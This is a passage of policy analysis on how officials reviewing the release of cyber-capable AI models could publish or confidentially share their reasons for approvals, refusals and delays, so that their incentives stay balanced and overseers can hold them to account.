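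Publishing reasons affects officials' incentives most evenly if it covers refusals and delays as well as approvals. A rule that covered only approvals would push officials towards caution, because critics could use the published reasons after an attack but would have none to use after a needless delay. A rule that covered only refusals would push officials the other way. Tech Policy Press proposes that every review end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release, release with conditions, limited access or a delay of fixed length, with written reasons for each. This record would help people who currently cannot find out how a delay has harmed them. A hospital that had suffered an attack could discover that officials were holding back a model able to find the flaw, and ask them why.

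Some of the reasons for a decision would reveal how to attack a computer network, so officials would have to keep them secret. They could still give them to an inspector general or to members of Congress with security clearance, who could question a bad approval or a needless delay without helping an attacker. These overseers could tell the public what went wrong only in general terms. But informed criticism from a few people with power over their agencies may influence officials more than criticism from a public that has to guess at the reasons.
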